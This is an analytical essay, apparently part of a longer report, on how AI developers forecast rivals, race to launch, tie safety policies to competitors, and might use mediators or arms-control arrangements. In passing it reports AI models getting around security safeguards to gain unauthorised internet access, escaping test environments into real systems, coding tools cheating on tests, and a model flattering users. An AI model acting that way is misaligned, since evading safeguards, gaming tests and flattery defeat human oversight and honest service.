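|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | What a released model can do | Stronger models that the rival keeps private |
| Time-horizon measurements | How long a task a model can complete | Progress since the model's release |
| Estimates of chips and data centres | How much computing a rival has | How well the rival uses it |
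| Staff who change employer | Methods, working practices and plans | Anything that happened after they left |
| Leaks and rumours | That a launch or result may be near | Details, and often whether the story is true |
| Customers | Prices, early versions and complaints | Research that isn't yet a product |
| Queries to a rival's public model | Its strengths and weaknesses | How the rival trained it, and what comes next |

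Most of these sources describe the past. For example, suppose a rival keeps each new model private for four months, and its models' time horizon doubles every four months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The rival's best public model would have half the time horizon of its best private model.

Legal filings can reveal more about a developer's future models. In November 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to disclose that it had met an internal threshold concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected of future models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published a report on its newest released model, which it didn't think had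 met the threshold. A rival that only tested that model would have missed the more important news in the prospectus.

AI companies also spread information through recruitment, sometimes deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who were drawn to Anthropic by a responsible practice to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

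Developers lose some information to theft. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites reports that hackers broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. Guarding against theft can make safety problems harder to spot. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees. The rest see a lightly edited version because some of the information is highly sensitive.

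Little is publicly known about whether developers use AI to track their rivals or forecast their launches. It would be an obvious use, since AI agents can read job advertisements, filings and test results far faster than people can. There is better evidence for defensive uses of AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a plan for AI to search the records of the company's own development work for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders.

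### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year. They had no official backing from either employer and used several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' timelines. By Buckmaster's account, they obtained key results on related equations on 15 August and had a computer-checked proof a week later. They then tried to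 turn the machine-written arguments into readable papers. On 3 September, after hearing that OpenAI had learned of their progress, Buckmaster contacted a mathematician there. OpenAI asked for details and offered computing resources.

OpenAI says it had already started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It tried several of the problems with a new internal model. About 10,000 agents working at once reached the Navier–Stokes result on 5 September, after 88 hours. Buckmaster spoke with OpenAI's researchers on 6 September, and OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

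The two sides disagree about where OpenAI's ideas came from. Buckmaster says his work in Codex influenced OpenAI's direction (Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*). OpenAI denies any ties to other research (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). It says that neither its researchers nor its agents looked at the mathematicians' private data. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI could not at first rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, but nothing proves that the private work trained the model.

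Buckmaster alleges that in private conversations Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice suggested leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. Bubeck gives a different account. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage their subject.

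Whoever is right about the data, OpenAI's account shows that news of others' progress prompted the project. If the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, it was exaggerated, because their August results did not solve the prize problem. But it suggested that such problems could now be solved, and OpenAI found a proof in less than four days. A developer may therefore lose much of its lead once a rival learns of its success, even if its methods stay secret.

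The case says less about safety, because publishing a proof is not dangerous in the way that releasing an undertested model might be.

### Announcements on the same day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which algebraic calculations are inherently hard. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026), from the Dutch site WATTBA, adds that OpenAI dates its result to 6 November, more than two weeks before releasing the proof.

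If OpenAI had its result by 6 November and published at a random moment in the next 30 days, the chance of publishing in the four hours after Anthropic's release would be about 0.6 per cent, so pure coincidence is unlikely. The most natural explanation is that OpenAI was still preparing its paper and hurried it out when Anthropic published. But Anthropic might have heard about OpenAI's result and rushed to publish first, or both might have planned to publish that week. The file name of OpenAI's paper includes the date 23 November, which could be the date of the final draft or of the release.

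The proofs don't settle the matter. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's techniques looked similar, but that Anthropic proved a somewhat stronger bound. If OpenAI had simply copied Anthropic's paper that afternoon, it could have claimed the stronger bound too.

The two companies had already shared an announcement date a month earlier, on 26 October, when both said their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another long-standing conjecture about hard problems, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Both had spoken to the magazine *Science*. Companies that talk to the same journalist may publish on the same date without either reacting to the other.

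For less specific news, a shared date is very weak evidence that one company was reacting to the other. If two companies each make a notable announcement on one working day in five, chosen at random, they will both announce something on the same day about ten times a year. To show that one launch caused another, an outsider would need other evidence, such as an internal message that changed the schedule or a statement like OpenAI's about the rumours.

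### Delays despite competition

In the autumn of 2026, the best-documented changes to developers' schedules were delays, and the companies gave safety as the reason. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin the main training of its next model until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

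Anthropic had also postponed some launches because its tools for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It plans to experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models.

These decisions show that close competition doesn't always make a developer hurry, though rivals may still have influenced them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, understood him to mean that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, and that the pause was meant to encourage a wider one. If so, the length of any future delay may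 depend on how rivals respond.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or taken it as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's early safety policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The change was less abrupt than it looked, because the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, as a personal post about the new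 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out.

The current version took effect in July 2026. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds three commitments that depend on competitors.

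| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay as needed until it does |
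| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold in Anthropic's November filing, so the first two commitments may soon depend mainly on what the company knows about its rivals. The first requires "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", which is a demanding test. If Anthropic had five serious competitors and thought each had an independent 5 per cent chance of developing one soon, it could be only 77 per cent sure that none would. To be 90 per cent sure, it would have to put each competitor's chance at about 2 per cent.

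None of the three commitments requires a delay if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are, or if it knows that a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases, and that it will often lack the information to be sure which case applies. But a company that wants to release a model has little reason to look hard for evidence that would oblige it to wait. A reliable forecast showing a long lead would make that obligation harder to avoid.

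OpenAI's policy puts the burden of proof the other way round. Under the framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that it would first do four things:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
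- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. OpenAI has since published a second framework, partly to meet European law, but the older one remains in use, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

If OpenAI is unsure about its rivals, its normal requirements stay in place, while the same doubt would free Anthropic from a duty to delay. OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has already released, which outsiders can test, but Anthropic's first commitment requires a forecast of what rivals will build. An error could weaken safety under either policy. OpenAI might underestimate a rival's safeguards and relax its own, and Anthropic might overestimate a rival's progress and decide that it can't wait.

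Brundage wrote in 2025 that the February version of Google DeepMind's policy, like the other two companies' policies, allowed it to relax safeguards if others did. If all three companies act on such clauses, one company relaxing its safeguards could lead the others to follow, and each change would give the others a reason for another. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to would slow this process but might not stop it.

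### Has competition shortened testing?

Brundage argues that developers are already cutting corners. In 2025, their published reports typically described a few days to a few weeks of external testing before release. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Brundage argues that better testing explains some of the change, but not all of it. Developers have built automated tests, know which problems to look for and no longer have to invent each procedure. If these improvements were the whole explanation, he says, developers would now fix a greater share of known or easily found problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding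 tools cheated on programming problems.

Testers would have to find faults much faster to do as well in two weeks as they once did in 12. If they find 20 per cent of the remaining serious faults each week, about 7 per cent are left after 12 weeks, but 64 per cent are left after two. To get down to 7 per cent in two weeks, they would have to find 74 per cent of the remaining faults each week. AI could perhaps speed up testing that much, although faults that appear only after long use would still take time to find.

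Brundage's examples show that developers missed or failed to fix some important faults during testing, but not that testing has become worse. Many more people now use these models for many more tasks, so they would find more faults even if testing had improved. The examples also don't show that competition was the cause, since a company might shorten testing to save money or satisfy customers. The length of external testing is also becoming a poorer measure, because outside evaluators now work inside some companies and can start long before a release.

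More recent events partly support both sides. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal testing environments, and some broke into real-world systems. This suggests safeguards had not kept up with the models. The delays that followed suggest developers will still take more time when they think the danger is serious enough.

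### Would a launch forecast bring releases forward?

Suppose developer A has finished training a model, and full safety testing takes eight weeks. Rival B will launch a similar model in one of the next eight weeks, with each week equally likely, and A must launch at least a week before B to count as first. Each week of testing is worth 1 to A because it avoids later failures.

Each extra week of testing is worth 1 to A but gives up a one-in-eight chance of launching first. If launching first is worth 4, the expected loss is 0.5 a week, so A completes its tests. If launching first is worth 12, the expected loss is 1.5 a week, which is more than testing gains, so A launches at once.

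If A has a perfect forecast of B's launch date and being first is worth 4, A cuts its testing short only when B will launch in week six, seven or eight, because A can then be first after at least five weeks of tests. If being first is worth 12, A always launches the week before B, whereas without the forecast it would not have tested at all.

| Who has a forecast? | Testing if being first is worth 4 | Testing if being first is worth 12 |
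|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A: 8 weeks | A: none |
| Only A | A: 7.25 weeks on average | A: 3.5 weeks on average |
| Both, and both can change their dates | First to launch: 5 weeks | First to launch: none |

A forecast therefore makes a careful developer slightly less careful, but gives a hurried one time to test. The benefit disappears if B can also predict A's plans. Each then moves its launch to just before the other's, until going first is no longer worth the lost testing. The developer that comes second no longer has a reason to rush, so it completes all eight weeks of testing. This resembles the formal race models described earlier, in which developers take the fewest precautions when they can see they are level.

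The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show which column is closer to reality. If competition is the main reason for shorter testing, being first must be quite valuable. Anthropic's willingness to delay suggests that this value is limited, at least for a company that expects to stay near the front. The value probably also varies with the product. A mathematician who publishes second may lose most of the credit, but a developer that releases a better model a month later can still win customers from its rivals.

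A launch forecast could also falsely reassure a rival, because a developer can use a powerful model in its own research long before selling it. If A learned that B would not launch for six months, A might take its time over testing, unaware that B was already using the model to build the next one. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it leads depends on when competitors will develop a highly capable model, not on when they will release it.

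## What arrangements would let rivals share the gains from better forecasts?

Rivals who can't believe each other's claims could give their secrets to a neutral mediator, perhaps an AI system, that tells both of them only what they need to strike a deal. To make the deal last, they would also need monitoring, small steps, or benefits that stop if one side cheats. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but had announced no limit on what either could build.

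### Which gains are there to share?

A forecast of a rival's behaviour creates gains to share only if it prevents losses. In the earlier example, where A could perfectly detect B's resolve, A kept everything saved by preventing wars. When there was no war to prevent, A gained only at B's expense. B had no reason to cooperate in either case.

When the detector prevents wars, as it did when B was resolute with probability 0.25, A could offer B part of the gain. If A promised to ask an irresolute B for 0.87 instead of 0.9, A would average about 0.83, more than the 0.80 it gets without the detector, and an irresolute B would get 0.13 instead of 0.1. But once the detector had identified B as irresolute, A would do better by breaking its promise and demanding 0.9. Sharing the gains can therefore require a binding commitment even when the original problem was only a lack of information.

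Rivals could start with a joint forecast based on public data, as in Kreps's proposal for simulators with common rules. They would first need a test record that both trusted. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a precedent in which a group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. But a forecast from public data leaves out each side's secrets, which are often what the two sides disagree about.

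### A mediator that keeps secrets

In another earlier example, B has a hidden weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. A could neutralise the weapon if it knew about it, so B keeps the weapon secret and fights. A confidential mediator could examine the weapon and tell A only that A's chance of winning is 0.4. Any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.5 would then be better for both sides than war.

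| What A learns | Result | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| What the weapon is | A neutralises it, and B gives way | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Only that its chance of winning is 0.4 | The mediator proposes 0.4 for A, and both accept | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An AI mediator could read far more files than a person could, and the two sides could erase it afterwards. It might work like this:

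1. The two sides agree on one question and a short list of possible answers.
2. Both inspect the AI model and keep a digital fingerprint of it, so that either would notice a later change.
3. Each side loads its secret files onto a computer that neither controls alone.
4. The computer gives both sides the same answer, and they destroy its memory together.

Each side has to trust the model, because whoever trained it could have hidden a bias that inspection would miss. One side's files could also include text written to mislead the model. Each side has to trust the hardware just as much, since a doctored chip could store the secrets, transmit them or run a different model. Daley describes hardware that could use cryptography to prove how its owner had used it without revealing the details. But the evidence is still limited. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow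 verification tasks, which doesn't show that such methods would withstand a hostile state.

Even a perfect machine's answers reveal some information. Ten yes-or-no questions can identify any number from 1 to 1,024, so a rival that could keep asking about the size of an arsenal would soon know it. In the example, A would also realise that B was hiding something and might search for it. If A found the weapon, B would get 0.3 instead of 0.6. B would therefore use the mediator only if A's chance of finding the weapon was below one third.

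### Why a side may still lie to it

In the earlier case, A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one. A mediator that knew B's strength could propose a division that matched those chances, giving a weak B 0.2 and a strong B 0.7. A weak B would then want to submit false files so that it looked strong and received 0.7. If the mediator exposed the lie, A could demand 0.9, and B would accept because it expects only 0.1 from war. A weak B would therefore lie unless the mediator caught such lies more than five times in six.

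Fey and Ramsay's proof, described earlier, also applies when the mediator is a machine. If the mediator relies on each side's claims about its own strength, and war would do little enough damage, some risk of war remains. Physical evidence could help, as could A's own intelligence about B, which A could give the mediator without showing it to B. Omissions would be harder to catch than forgeries, because B could submit genuine records of its best units and leave out a fuel shortage.

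### Monitoring that also helps an attacker

A mediator's answer may soon be out of date, so a lasting agreement on weapons or AI needs continuing checks. States seldom agree to such checks, even though arming wastes resources just as war does. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain the reason in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

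Suppose B would gain 0.4 if it armed secretly and succeeded, and lose 0.5 if A caught it. B then complies only if A would catch it at least 44 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the agreement can give A at most 0.6 of the prize, because B would close its sites and arm openly if A got more. War is worth 0.5 to A before inspections, so A attacks if inspections raise its chance of winning by more than 0.1.

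| Rise in A's chance of winning for every 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.02 | 44% | 50% | Yes, but only just |
| 0.04 | 44% | 25% | No |

Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible if inspections gave A no military advantage, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither side would be weaker than without a deal, and both would save the costs of arming. In their account, secret arming leads to war only because the monitoring side can't promise not to exploit what it learns, so the lack of information results partly from a commitment problem.

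According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after 1991 because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman also studied the Cold War. They chose these three settings because they cover very different periods, weapons and states, and because their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries.

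Daley applies the argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, which makes them easier to monitor than biology laboratories. But the same data centre may serve customers, spies and the armed forces. An inspector who checked its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were.

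Better AI makes this harder in one respect, because a system that is better at detecting a secret training run is also better at inferring other secrets from the same records, including records that a rival stored years earlier. The inspected country may then release less data, making its rival more doubtful and more insistent on access. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors took away.

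How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. More accurate instruments might have made either number easier to accept, but the two governments would still have had to choose between them.

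### Could a treaty or a cartel control AI?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in 2025 in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control can't work for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread across the whole economy. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's forces. But checking an AI model might require access to its algorithms and training data, which could expose military and commercial secrets.

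*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a more hopeful case for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and became extensive later. An AI agency could also start small and promote access to the technology's benefits alongside its inspections. It could begin with sites that hold few secrets, but that doesn't explain how it could later inspect the sites that hold many.

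Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would try to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI, for example by giving military systems digital watermarks, separate hardware or reasoning that inspectors could follow. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of a market. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out could have cost it $600 million a year.

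The cartel would make military AI easier to observe without limiting how powerful it became. Vaynman and Volpe also say it could work only if nobody could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought a limited advantage, and the rules didn't expose companies' important secrets. A state that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would have too strong a reason to cheat.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

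A leader could instead pay a laggard to stay out of the race, but a promise of regular payments would be hard to believe. Once the leader was too far ahead to catch, it would have no reason to keep paying. If it paid everything in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful AI and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. This keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research. Accidents also become rarer, because only one side is trying out new systems.

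When finishing first is very valuable, the deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is moderate. In one of the model's examples, it works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. But if the everyday benefits of AI research are small, a large enough gap always prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts the deal or gives up.

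A more accurate forecast of the gap could therefore save the deal or end it. Better information would lead the leader to resume sharing if it had thought the gap was three when it was really two, and to stop sharing if it had thought the gap was two when it was really three.

The deal can work even if monitoring is imperfect, but the laggard has to accept that its rival will get the most powerful AI first. A government that expected to be at its rival's mercy afterwards might refuse the deal, however much older technology it was offered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build weapons, required less of most of its members.

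A leader also needs to know how long it can pause without losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes this from how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. If a follower six months behind could retrace the leader's steps at twice the speed, the leader could pause for only three months.

### Small steps and promises made by software

Rivals that don't trust each other enough for one large exchange might manage a series of small ones. Suppose that at each step, each side gives up 0.6 to provide something worth 1 to the other, such as access to another site. Both gain 0.4 a step. A side that cheats saves 0.6 but loses the gains from all later steps, so it does better by keeping its word if there is always more than a 60 per cent chance of another step. If both sides knew which step was the last, this would break down, because each would plan to cheat at the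 end, foresee that the other would too, and cheat earlier.

Mueller similarly thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Small steps are less useful against a rival that expects one breakthrough to end its need for cooperation, because that breakthrough would be the final step.

AI agents might be able to make promises that people can't. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two agents that commit to bargaining programs and can verify each other's commitments. One program might demand everything if it could prove that the other would give way, and otherwise insist on at least half. Such programs could make an agreement binding, but they could also cause a conflict. If one agent commits to demanding 50 per cent and the other to demanding 70 per cent, neither can back down.

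DiGiovanni's model assumes that the commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. A government would have trouble making its commitment fully credible, because it could usually switch off or replace the machine that made it.

### What existed in late 2026

On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical. But the presidents' summit ended without a formal AI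 agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The channel was still in development in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the governments also planned to share good practice in testing models. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

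Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

Outside assessors learn much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

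| Arrangement | What it reveals | To whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Views on risks and, if plans go ahead, testing practices | The two governments | How fast and how far either develops AI |
| US-China incident channel | Serious incidents, once it is running | The other government | Whether a report is true or complete |
| Shenzhen understanding | A shared principle, but no facts about weapons | The public, through officials' accounts | What counts as human involvement, and how to check it |
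| Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents, and outside tests "where appropriate" | Other signatories and testers | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal evidence about risk | METR, then readers of its reports | Narrow redactions, and what Anthropic does about the findings |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Evidence within an agreed scope | The assessors, then readers of their reports | Redactions, requests to delay publication, and what OpenAI does about the findings |

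METR's position inside Anthropic and OpenAI resembles that of a confidential mediator. Anthropic's safety policy makes some of its commitments depend on how well competitors contain risk. If both companies allowed it, METR could tell Anthropic whether OpenAI met an agreed standard without revealing how. But a common assessor would also attract spies, and it couldn't report on Chinese developers that hadn't given it access.

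### What companies may tell each other

American competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices or output. Exchanging confidential commercial plans can be evidence of such an agreement, and can itself be illegal if it harms competition. Until 2023, under official guidance for American health care, enforcers would normally not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers. A forecast of the next AI launch would need recent information about a single company, which would fail the last two conditions.

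The legal risk depends on what developers share. They can make a good case for sharing a newly discovered security flaw or a method of testing for danger. Sharing launch dates is riskier, and in the launch example above it could lead to less testing.

A joint promise to delay could do more for safety, but it looks most like an agreement to restrict output, which is why subscribers sued four developers in September. A government rule would carry less legal risk than a private agreement, as would an assessor that reported only whether each company met a safety standard. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would probably need similar government backing, though American legal protection wouldn't make a Chinese company comply.

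### If nobody can enforce the terms

The main objection to these proposals is that a forecast helps rivals agree only if they can keep to the terms. Delaney, as described earlier, considers this the more serious problem for advanced AI. Mazarr, who proposes formal pledges not to attack a rival's AI programme, concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for such pledges to be enough on their own.

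The objection is weaker for information that both sides want to share. Suppose an AI system escapes from a Chinese laboratory and damages American networks, and American officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that China did it deliberately. If the escape was an accident, China would want to tell them so, even without a treaty requiring it. But a deliberate attacker would also call the attack an accident, so the message alone should not change the estimate. If China could always support a true explanation with convincing records, and an attacker could fake such records only 20 per cent of the time, receiving convincing records would lower the estimate to about 12 per cent. The incident channel would therefore be more useful if the two countries agreed in advance on what evidence to send.

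Limits on AI development are harder to sustain, because someone has to punish violations as well as detect them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the IAEA can only report violations, and leaves sanctions or military action to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action, so if either broke a similar AI agreement, the other would have to respond itself. It could resume its own programme or withhold technology, but only if the violation hadn't already put it too far behind.

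Several of the proposals fail when a leader expects a decisive and lasting advantage, because it then has no reason to share knowledge with a distant laggard, accept Daley's monitoring or stay in Vaynman and Volpe's cartel. The threat of sabotage, discussed earlier, is meant to cover this case, but it carries its own risk of war. Forecasts would support an agreement if they showed that leads were likely to be short, but would undermine it if they showed that one side was about to win for good.

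Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree before they know who is ahead. If each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and racing takes 0.1 from each side's payoff, both expect 0.4 from racing and would gain from an equal split. Once a forecast puts one side's chance at 90 per cent, that side expects 0.8 from racing and will no longer accept half. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty can also help adversaries reach arms control agreements, for example when a change of leader makes a rival harder to predict. States that had relied on informal understandings then seek lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while those that had expected deception may take a chance on agreements with intensive verification. An AI adviser that predicted the new leader's behaviour well could remove the reason for either kind of agreement.
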